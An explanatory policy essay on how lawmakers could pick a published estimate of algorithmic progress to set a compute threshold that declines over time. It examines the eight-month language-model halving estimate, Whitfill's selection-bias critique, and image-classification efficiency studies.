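# Choosing an estimate of algorithmic progress for a declining compute threshold

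## What a declining threshold needs from an estimate

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which legal duties apply to an artificial intelligence (AI) model or its developer. It is set in terms of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable and so potentially more dangerous. Over time, however, better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold no longer covers some models as capable as those it once covered.

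A declining threshold is a compute threshold that a stated formula lowers over time to make up for algorithmic progress. The formula needs a rate, which lawmakers would have to take from a published estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given performance has been falling. The estimate they pick is the anchor estimate. The several candidates differ, partly because they measure different things on different models.

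### The thresholds now in law

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10,000 A100s would take a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 operations and about a year to reach 10^26. A real training run would take longer because chips do not work at full speed throughout.

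The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold of 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

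California's threshold is ten times higher. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The state is still building on that law, and on November 18, 2026, it announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in a press release titled *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

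The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to notify the federal government of models above that threshold and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on entering office (*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*). The current federal debate concerns a lower proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. On November 30, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that this cutoff would burden smaller developers. He put the leading models at roughly 10^27, a hundred times higher (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

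There is also some disagreement about which operations to count. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large body of data. Post-training includes later stages, such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, that make the model more capable or usable. Under a recital of the EU's AI Act, the cumulative total includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. Those proportions date from 2024, and developers have since put far more work into post-training.

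### Why a fixed threshold stops tracking capability

Algorithmic progress means the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given performance, through better algorithms or data. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, considers the name a bit of a misnomer, because much of the gain may come from data. In Epoch's example, OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and its small model gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made up of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A regulator who knew only their training compute would have had no reason to treat the two models differently.

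In December 2026, Anthropic provided evidence that this now matters at the frontier. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of its Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. The figure includes post-training, according to a clarification relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan attributes the low figure to rapid algorithmic progress and considers training compute an insufficient indicator of capability. So on compute alone, most of a leading developer's 2026 models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, though the EU's lower threshold may still cover many of them.

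The word "most" in Kaplan's statement allows for exceptions, which may be the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought the statement was consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26, and guessed that several versions of the smaller Opus had used less. If he is right, Kaplan's statement and Sacks's much higher figure for the leading models are closer than they look. The statement also doesn't include a rate of algorithmic progress. Calculating one would require Anthropic to say how much compute the same capability took earlier.

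A fixed threshold has a second problem, which is a reason to raise it rather than lower it. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, so more and more models cross any given threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to handle many qualifying models or raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler add that experience may show the models just over the threshold to be fairly harmless, and that cheaper computing brings smaller developers under rules meant for large ones. Lowering the threshold makes these problems worse. Whether it should fall therefore depends on its purpose, but a threshold meant to track capability has to fall for as long as algorithmic progress continues.

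### The formula

Let T0 be the threshold on the day the law takes effect and t the number of months since then. Let h be the halving time, meaning the months it takes for the training compute needed for a given performance to fall by half. The declining threshold is

T(t) = T0 × 2^(−t/h)

After h months, the exponent is −1 and the threshold is half its starting value; after 2h months, it is a quarter. Many studies instead report an annual factor, the factor by which the training compute needed falls in one year. The annual factor equals 2^(12/h), so h equals 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the annual factor.

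| Halving time | Annual factor | Share of the threshold left after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8.0 | 12.5% |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 35% |
| 16 months | 1.7 | 59% |
| 24 months | 1.4 | 71% |

Doubling the halving time reduces the annual factor to its square root, so an error of a few months matters much more when the halving time is short than when it is long.

Suppose a law starts with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and adopts a halving time of eight months, the central figure of the best-known estimate for language-model pretraining. After two years, the threshold has halved three times, falling by a factor of 8 to 1.25 × 10^25. It falls below the EU's current threshold of 10^25 after about 27 months. If eight months is the true rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to reach at the start takes 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, so the law still covers models trained to reach it.

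Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. A developer who spends 1.25 × 10^25 operations using methods eight times as efficient as those of the reference date has an effective compute of 10^26. A threshold that declines in ordinary operations is therefore fixed in effective compute, provided the formula has the right rate. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better proxy for risk than raw training compute, but much harder to measure. The formula avoids the need to measure it by assuming that one rate holds for every developer and every year. Epoch AI calls the assumption of equal efficiency across developers "clearly false", since some have better algorithms and data than others. A developer with unusually good methods could therefore reach the capability in question while still below the threshold, and one with poor methods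 would cross the threshold with a weaker model.

A related measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the effect of a single innovation. Heim and Koessler cite gains of up to 5 to 20 times for post-training enhancements. Such a gain cannot go into the formula directly because it is not a rate over time. Converting it to one would require knowing when developers adopted the innovation and how often comparable innovations appear.

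### What to ask of each estimate

A legislature choosing among estimates needs to know what level of performance each one holds fixed, which models and years it covers, how wide its uncertainty interval is, and whether outsiders can recompute it.

The fixed performance is sometimes a level of pretraining loss, the average error of a pretrained model in predicting text it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, which makes it convenient for fitting trends. But it is a technical measure that does not directly show how well a model can carry out real tasks. Kaplan also points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so an estimate based on loss leaves out whatever developers gain in that later stage. Benchmark scores are closer to what lawmakers usually worry about. However, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that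 most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, with models bunching near the top score. To address this, they combine results from many benchmarks into a single capability index. Even then, developers can tune models to do well on tests without a matching improvement in ordinary use, and Epoch AI warns that this would make progress look faster than it is.

Coverage matters because the formula takes a rate from one set of models and applies it to another. A trend fitted to image classifiers may not hold for language models, and a trend that ends in 2023 doesn't reflect methods developers have adopted since. None of the estimates Epoch AI reviewed fully captures improvements in post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for it. If a law counts that compute, as the EU's does, but lowers its threshold at a rate measured only on pretraining, the rate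 will leave out progress in part of what the law counts.

Each study in Epoch AI's review gives a range for the true rate of algorithmic progress. Together, these ranges run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, or from a halving time of more than seven years to one of about six weeks. After one year, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to 9 × 10^25 at the slowest rate and to 3 × 10^23 at the fastest. Nobody proposes either extreme as a schedule, and Epoch AI still thinks a rate of several times a year is likely, since different methods point that way. But a central figure written into a statute without its range would look far more certain than it is.

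Whether outsiders can recompute an estimate depends mostly on the data. The usual method needs each model's training compute, release date and a measure of its capability. Developers often keep training compute secret, so researchers estimate it, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. If outsiders overstate the compute of the newest models more than that of older ones, they will underestimate the rate of progress. Developers could supply better figures from their own records, and two have begun to publish some of theirs. But a regulator would have difficulty defending a rate based on private records in court, and using one gives the companies influence over the threshold that will bind them.

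## The eight-month halving estimate for language-model pretraining

The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Epoch AI, MIT and Northeastern University. The study is the most obvious candidate for an anchor estimate because it measures language-model pretraining directly, covers 2012 to 2023, and has public code and data. Ho and colleagues posted a preprint in March 2024 and revised it for that year's NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The abstracts of both versions give a halving time of about eight months, but with very different ranges.

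### The models and the measure

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models, mostly from about 200 papers, and evaluated 25 models themselves. For each model they needed a publication date, the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts during training), the size of the training dataset and a score on one of three benchmarks. About 231 models had all of these. The benchmarks are WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, which consists of older newspaper text. Researchers have used them for many years, so Ho and colleagues could compare a model from 2012 with one from 2023. The main analysis includes at most three models per paper, so that a few papers with many similar models don't dominate it.

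The score is perplexity, which equals e^L, where L is the pretraining loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions of the next token (a word or part of a word) are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The study therefore holds fixed how well a model predicts encyclopedia and newspaper text.

The models are also small by current standards. Of those with known training compute, about 80% used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. The top of that range is a thousandth of the EU's threshold and a ten-thousandth of California's, so a law would be applying the rate to models far larger than most of those used to estimate it. This matters because later experiments suggest that efficiency gains vary with scale.

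Ho and colleagues also left out some kinds of model that they expected to scale differently, including those made by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A rate estimated from this dataset therefore doesn't reflect the compute that distillation can save. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original BERT model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT.

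### From a scaling law to a halving time

The method starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. Ho and colleagues used the one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and dataset. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to the limited amount of data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from results.

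Ho and colleagues modeled algorithmic progress by replacing N and D with effective parameters and effective data, which grow every year even if the actual numbers stay the same. A model from 2020 with a billion parameters might perform like a model from 2018 with more than a billion. In the fitted equation, β measures how quickly the data term shrinks as the dataset grows, and β_year measures how quickly it shrinks as time passes. Dividing β_year by β gives the yearly growth in effective data. The same division for parameters, α_year/α, gives the yearly growth in effective parameters.

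Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. A doubling time equals ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the growth rate. If T_N, T_D and T_C are the doubling times for effective parameters, data and compute, it follows that

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If algorithmic progress doubles effective compute in T_C months, the compute needed for a given performance halves in the same time, so T_C is the halving time to use for a declining threshold.

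In the preprint's fit, α_year is 0.004 and α is 0.068 for parameters, which gives growth of about 0.06 a year and a doubling time of nearly 12 years. For data, β_year is 0.036 and β is 0.040, which gives growth of 0.90 a year and a doubling time of about 9.2 months. The two growth rates sum to 0.96 a year, which gives a halving time of about 8.7 months. The preprint's central figure of 8.4 months differs slightly because it is the median of many refits to resampled data.

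These numbers are only weak evidence that nearly all the progress came from using data better. Neither yearly constant is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. When one is higher in a refit, the other tends to be lower, and only their combination is reasonably stable. Epoch AI adds that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the estimated gain to parameters. A law could therefore use the combined halving time, but not the separate rates for data and parameters.

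Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation, with different constants or fitting settings. They compared them by leaving out one language model at a time, fitting each version to the rest and checking how well it predicted the missing one. Their preferred version has separate values of A and B for each benchmark but a single rate of progress. Another version predicted slightly better, but it gave each benchmark its own rate, so a legislature would have had to choose between a rate for Wikipedia text and one for newspaper text. Nearly all the versions omit the irreducible loss E, which could not be estimated precisely from the data.

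They also rejected a simpler specification that uses only total compute. It predicted poorly, and it treats a model with one parameter and 10^24 tokens of data as equal to one with 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens, which makes no sense. Rejecting it was justified, but its halving times of one to five months show how much the estimate can depend on the form of the equation.

### The results

The preferred specification in the preprint gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or an annual factor of 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. When Ho and colleagues pooled the ten specifications that predicted best, the median was 7.8 months and the interval was 1.5 to 17.6 months, or an annual factor of 1.6 to 256. The pooled interval is wider because it includes disagreement among specifications as well as noise in the data. It therefore better represents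 the uncertainty for a legislature that has no independent reason to trust one equation over another.

Some checks barely changed the central figure. Solving for the halving time numerically, assuming that developers divide compute optimally between parameters and data, gave 8.6 months. Allowing for an irreducible loss gave 8.8 months.

The definition of training data made more difference. Many older models went through the same dataset repeatedly, and some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes. If D counts every token each time the model sees it, instead of dataset size, the preprint's median falls to 3.5 months. If that count also treats models with an unreported number of passes as having made one, the median is 9.1 months. Ho and colleagues kept dataset size for simplicity. They also point out that repeated data becomes less and less useful, which is a fair objection to counting every pass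 in full. But an industry lawyer or a safety advocate could find a defensible definition that moves the rate in the direction they prefer.

Ho and colleagues extrapolate from their rate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 would have improved performance as much as using about 22,000 times more compute. They call this extrapolation naive because they did not directly observe a gain of 22,000 times, or even 10,000 times, in their data. Few early researchers trained models large enough for such a comparison. The total is also very sensitive to the rate. Over nine years, a halving time of 7.5 months compounds to about 22,000 times, but one of 8.4 months compounds to only about 7,400 times. A declining threshold would compound in the same way, so any error in the rate would make the threshold less accurate each year.

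A more direct method is to choose a level of perplexity and see how much compute successive models needed to reach it. In the revised study, Ho and colleagues used the levels reached by Megatron-LM and ALiBi and got halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months. Both are longer than the main estimate, though within its wider range. The preprint had given 14.9 months for Megatron-LM's level but only 5.9 for GPT-2's. Each of these trends depends on a handful of models and on the chosen level of perplexity, so Ho and colleagues relied on the statistical method instead.

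### What the method cannot separate

Newer models tended to be both larger and better designed, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in loss came from more compute and how much from better algorithms. The fitted equation estimates each contribution, but the estimates depend on models that break this pattern, such as small recent ones, and on the assumed form of the equation.

The method also doesn't separate better algorithms from better data. If developers filter their data more carefully and reach the same perplexity with fewer tokens, the estimate includes that gain as algorithmic progress. This hardly matters for setting the level of a threshold, since the compute needed has fallen either way. It matters more for predicting whether the rate will continue, and for judging whether developers without access to the best data have gained as much.

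*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a LessWrong post, offers a rough way to separate the two by analyzing a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on the same dataset. With data held constant, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026, a halving time of around 17 months. Adding an estimate of the gains from data raised the rate to about 2.2 a year, closer to Ho and colleagues' 2.8. That estimate relies heavily on anecdotal information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2, and it includes better use of data as well as better data. Some of the winning techniques may also not work in larger models. Even so, the comparison suggests that a substantial part of the eight-month figure may reflect data.

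Differences in how researchers ran the benchmarks also add uncertainty. In the study, a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Switching one older model from whole words to parts of words, with no other change to its design, cut perplexity by about 30%, as much as three years of progress. Changes in text preprocessing shifted perplexity by around 10%. Ho and colleagues argue that average evaluation practice can't have changed enough each year to explain their trend, and adding a term for vocabulary size barely changed the result. In the revised study, they also checked which models had trained on the benchmark texts. Roughly one in eight had trained on the test text itself, which makes a low perplexity much weaker evidence of progress. Excluding those models, along with the few that had trained on neither part of the benchmark, gave a halving time of 5.7 months, compared with 6.1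 for the full revised dataset, so contamination doesn't seem to drive the result.

The estimate is also an average over many years. Ho and colleagues compared progress before and after several cutoff years. They found a pronounced difference only for the start of 2017, with faster progress afterward, but they caution that the test could easily miss smaller changes. Progress was probably uneven. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and nearly all leading language models have since used this architecture. In the revised study, its compute-equivalent gain was about 9.6, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5, which is nearly two years' worth of progress. A threshold that falls smoothly would be too high just after such a jump and might be too low when progress is slow. A regulator also couldn't use this method to detect the jump within a year or so and adjust the schedule.

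### Whitfill's selection-bias critique

These problems make the estimate noisier, but a more serious one could bias it in one direction. Like the threshold formula, the fitted equation assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that developers differ in efficiency and choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. If developers with better algorithms tend to use more compute, or less, the estimated rate will be wrong, and adding more models of the same kind to the data won't correct it.

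A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose one developer is always twice as efficient as another, and both double their efficiency between year 1 and year 2, so the true annual factor is 2. Both also use four times as much compute in year 2 as in year 1. Performance depends only on effective compute (compute times efficiency).

| Year | Developer | Efficiency | Compute, if the better developer uses more | Resulting effective compute | Compute, if the better developer uses less | Resulting effective compute |
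|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | Better | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Worse | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| 2 | Better | 4 | 16 | 64 | 4 | 16 |

A researcher can see each model's compute, date and performance, but not its developer's efficiency. If the more efficient developer uses more compute, a model with 4 units of compute performs as well in year 2 as in year 1. The researcher would conclude that there had been no algorithmic progress, even though both developers had doubled their efficiency.

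If the better developer uses less compute, the error goes the other way. Within each year, the model with four times the compute has only twice the effective compute, so the researcher would infer that it takes four times the compute to gain what really takes only twice as much. Between the two years, effective compute at 4 units rises from 4 to 16, which is two doublings. The researcher would count each doubling as a fourfold increase in compute and estimate an annual factor of 16 instead of 2.

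Whitfill proves the general result for a simplified equation with only the data term. Let ε be the amount by which a developer's data efficiency is above or below the average for its date, on a logarithmic scale. Then

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × (years since the reference date) − β × ε

Ho and colleagues' method omits the last term. If ε is higher for models with more data, the fitted β is too large and β_year is too small, so the estimated rate of progress, β_year/β, is too low. The estimate is too high if ε is lower for models with more data. The proof needs only mild assumptions, such as that datasets have grown over time and that more data helps, plus a technical assumption that any negative relationship between ε and data is not too strong. The same argument applies to parameters.

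Whitfill doesn't know in which direction the real data bias the estimate. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers and algorithms, which would make the estimate too low. But a company with better algorithms may need less data to release the leading model, which would make the estimate too high. His hypothetical example is Anthropic beating xAI with less data. Anthropic's recent disclosure about its training compute fits that pattern if rivals with similar capabilities used more compute. But the disclosure concerns 2026 and is weak evidence about the mostly academic models of 2012 to 2023.

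Whitfill ran simulations to see how large the bias could be, using the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data. He set the true rate at 45% a year and varied the correlation between dataset size and unobserved efficiency. The estimate averaged 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and 93% with a correlation of −0.5. If these are continuous growth rates, as in the original equation, the true halving time in the simulation is about 18 months, and the estimates are about 50 months and 9 months. So a moderate negative correlation could make an 18-month halving time look close to the published eight months. Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes too seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

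He also makes a rough comparison with experiments in which researchers train models with the same algorithms and vary only the scale, so selection bias can't arise. These experiments give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' value is about 0.04. Since β is the denominator of the rate, Ho and colleagues could have overstated the rate by a factor of around nine. The halving time would then be about six years instead of eight months, with an annual factor of only 1.1, and there would be little reason for a declining threshold.

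The ninefold figure is much less secure than the general argument. Whitfill calls it "very much a first-pass argument", since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of their models, most of which are in a range where the Chinchilla law is hard to distinguish from an earlier law with a much smaller exponent. Another possible reason is that their main fit omits the irreducible loss. The experimental β describes how quickly the loss approaches a floor, and a curve fitted without a floor will usually look flatter. Ho and colleagues tried adding a floor and got nearly the same β, but their fitted floor was close to zero, so this was a weak test of that explanation.

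Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, called Whitfill's critique "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. His best guess for total progress is nevertheless about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. That guess includes post-training, which the 2024 study excludes, so it doesn't replace the pretraining figure. But it shows that Ho, the lead author of the best-known estimate, doesn't think a rate of about 3 times a year is a good measure of how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling now.

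Whitfill's argument also applies to almost every other estimate that compares existing models. He suggests running experiments that assign algorithms or compute at random, or finding an outside event that changed how much compute developers used without changing their algorithms.

### Which version a law would cite

The revised study appeared in the NeurIPS proceedings with different numbers. Ho and colleagues had reviewed their dataset again, corrected errors, and changed how they pooled the specifications. They now took the best fitting setting for each equation, whereas the earlier version took the ten best combinations of equation and setting, several of which could share the same equation. The new method gives more weight to disagreement over the form of the equation.

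| Halving time in months | Preprint | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred specification (95% interval) | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Pooled specifications (95% interval) | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) |
| Interval in the abstract | 5 to 14 (95%) | 2 to 22 (90%) |

The abstracts make the increase in uncertainty between the preprint and the published version look larger than it was. The preprint's range of 5 to 14 months comes from the preferred specification, while the published abstract's range of 2 to 22 months comes from the pooled specifications. Most of the extra uncertainty was already in the body of the preprint. The headline figure of eight months was close to both central estimates in the preprint, but in the published version it is close only to the pooled one. The preferred specification's estimate has moved to 6.1 months, which raises the annual factor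 from 2.7 to 3.9.

In its 2026 review, Epoch AI lists the study at 3 times a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64 times, which is the published range of 2 to 22 months converted to annual factors. Epoch AI calls this a 95% interval, but it is a 90% interval in the published abstract, and the paper's own 95% interval is wider. The 2 months was rounded up from 1.7, which converts to about 130 times a year rather than 64. Ho and colleagues are skeptical of such fast rates and say they include them for transparency.

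Whitfill also found a bug in the study's code. According to Epoch AI, fixing it didn't change the numbers much, and the central estimate is still about a threefold gain in efficiency per year. An outsider could find the error only because the code was public, which is partly a reason to use the study as an anchor. But a legislature could adopt a rate and later learn of a mistake in the calculation behind it.

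A law that cited the preprint's abstract would therefore have roughly the right central figure but a range that the study's authors have replaced. This mistake is easy to make because Epoch AI's summary page for the study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, still gives the original range of 5 to 14 months. There is also no obvious official figure to cite instead. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on November 5, 2026, lists growth rates for training compute, chip performance and capabilities, but none for algorithmic progress.

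A legislature that wanted to use the study should cite the NeurIPS version, state whether the rate comes from the preferred or the pooled specifications, and provide a way to correct the rate if the authors revise it again. The wider range reflects noise in the data and variation in results across the equations, but all the equations leave out differences between developers, so even this range does not account for the bias that Whitfill describes.

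## The estimates from image classification

Ho and colleagues had to infer how much compute improves performance by comparing models from many developers, which exposes their estimate to Whitfill's critique. Image classification allows a more direct measurement, because researchers can afford to retrain old and new models and count the operations each needs to reach the same accuracy. That method gave a halving time of about 16 months. A later study of image classification used a fitted equation instead and got about nine months.

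### Retraining models to AlexNet's accuracy

AlexNet is the neural network whose success at classifying photographs in 2012 set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020), then at OpenAI, calculated how much less compute later models needed to match AlexNet's performance on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test photographs, a percentage called its top-5 accuracy. Hernandez and Brown trained public re-implementations of later models, mostly with standard settings, until each reached at least that accuracy.

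"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" calculates a model's training compute by multiplying the operations per image, the number of images in the dataset and the number of passes through it. AlexNet took 90 passes. To match AlexNet's accuracy, EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 model, took four passes and used about half as many operations per image, so it needed 44 times less compute. Over seven years, this means the compute required halved about every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 a year.

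Only five models after AlexNet set a new record for efficiency, so the trend rests on six points. It also depends on small choices. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 passes, and if its training had ended there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain instead of a 44-fold one. That would lengthen the halving time by only about a tenth, because it depends on the logarithm of the gain. They also smoothed the schedule that controls how fast a model adjusts its parameters, which often raised the measured efficiency of later models two- to fourfold.

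Hernandez and Brown think their method underestimates progress. Developers designed the later models to be more accurate than AlexNet and didn't tune them to reach AlexNet's accuracy with little compute. The re-implemented AlexNet probably also started from better initial values than the original, which makes the oldest model look more efficient than it was. And the method can measure progress only after a capability exists, so the 44-fold gain leaves out AlexNet's own advance to an accuracy that no earlier system had reached. Hernandez and Brown argue that new capabilities of this kind might represent gains of 100-fold or more.

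The selection bias Whitfill describes should matter much less here. Hernandez and Brown measured the compute needed to reach a fixed score, so they didn't have to estimate the effect of compute from differences between developers.

### A fitted equation for the same field

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, took the approach that they and Ho later applied to language models. They collected published results for 124 ImageNet models and estimated each one's compute from its paper. Their measure was top-1 accuracy, which counts only a model's first guess. They fitted the equation

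P = σ(C) × σ(D)

Here P is accuracy, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale:

C = α_1 + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

D has the same form, with the number of training images in place of compute. Because the two factors multiply, a model with too little data can't reach high accuracy no matter how much compute it uses.

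A year of progress raises C by α_year, and doubling compute raises it by α_compute × ln 2, so the compute needed to reach a given C halves every α_compute × ln 2 / α_year years. The fitted values of 0.154 and 0.159 give a halving time of about eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to resampled data, the average halving time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.40 months. At that average, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, and the interval corresponds to factors of 1.4 to 10.

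The data constrain this equation only weakly. Quite different sets of constants fit almost equally well, and most of the models are from the later years. Erdil and Besiroglu added assumptions that pull most of the constants toward zero, because without them about 5% of the refits gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. They also assumed a constant rate of progress, because they had too few early models to tell whether it had changed. Whitfill's critique also applies to their result.

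The models in both studies are also very different from those that compute thresholds cover. Erdil and Besiroglu put AlexNet's training compute at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly 200 million times less than California's threshold.

### Why the two estimates differ

Erdil and Besiroglu's interval includes 16 months, so the two studies don't strictly conflict. But a schedule has to use one halving time. After two years, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have fallen to 3.5 × 10^25 with a 16-month halving time and to 1.6 × 10^25 with a nine-month one.

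Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons for the gap. One is that AlexNet's accuracy, about 63% on their top-1 measure, is a low bar. Early models can get over a low bar just by using more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter less. However, their own equation gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, less than half of Hernandez and Brown's figure, so the choice of level can't explain the whole gap. Hernandez and Brown also tried a higher bar, the accuracy of a 2015 model called ResNet-50, and reported a halving time of 17 months. (The tenfold gain over four years that they list for it actually works out at about 14.)

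The other reason is that re-implemented models benefit from modern software, which hides some of the progress since the originals. This would matter a lot for training time or cost, but less for compute, because a faster software library mostly performs the same operations in less time. Modern software could still have affected some of Erdil and Besiroglu's own figures, because one of their two ways of estimating compute multiplies training time by an assumed rate of chip use.

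The two estimates most likely differ because of method. Hernandez and Brown observed the least compute that any model used to reach one score, while Erdil and Besiroglu inferred an average rate from models with many different scores. The studies also cover different models, because Erdil and Besiroglu left out those that involve neural architecture search, in which a program looks for a good design, such as EfficientNet. That probably doesn't explain the difference, since Hernandez and Brown measured a 25-fold gain up to 2018, before EfficientNet, which implies nearly the same halving time as the full period.

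### The accuracy level a law would have to name

A law that defined its rate by the compute needed for a given performance would have to specify the level of performance. Erdil and Besiroglu used their equation to calculate the halving time at five levels of top-1 accuracy. The last two columns show each result as an annual factor and the effect of that factor on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Top-1 accuracy | Halving time | Annual factor | Threshold after one year |
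|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5 | 2.9 × 10^25 |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000 | 4 × 10^20 |

The halving time falls by less than a third as accuracy rises from 60% to 84%. At 88% accuracy, it is about three weeks, and a threshold that halved that often would soon cover almost every model anyone trains.

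The form of the equation probably accounts for this jump. A model's predicted accuracy can't exceed the data factor, σ(D). With the fitted constants, that ceiling is about 86% for a 2012 model trained on AlexNet's 1.28 million images, so no amount of compute would get it to 88%. Once better methods or more data lift the ceiling past 88%, the compute needed drops from infinite to finite. A halving time calculated near that point is a poor measure of how fast researchers were improving their algorithms. The best models trained without additional data had reached only about 87% at the time.

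This is a problem for a legislature, because it worries about the most capable models. Few models reach the highest scores, and the benchmark is close to its limit there. An easier level gives a steadier rate, but for a capability that may no longer concern anyone. A reasonable compromise would be to name several levels well below the top score, calculate the rate at each and use the median. If the law named only one level, companies and advocates would have a strong incentive to fight over which one.

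### Translation and reinforcement learning

Hernandez and Brown also looked at systems that translate English into French. The transformer matched Seq2Seq, a system from three years earlier, with 61 times less compute, and GNMT, from one year earlier, with nine times less. Those gains imply halving times of six and four months. But both comparisons end with the transformer, one of the most important advances of the decade, so they reflect that one advance more than a trend. Halving times for game-playing systems were as short or shorter, including 25 days for the video game Dota 2. Each of these figures compares two systems from one research group over a year or less, and Hernandez and Brown caution against treating them like the figures for vision and translation.

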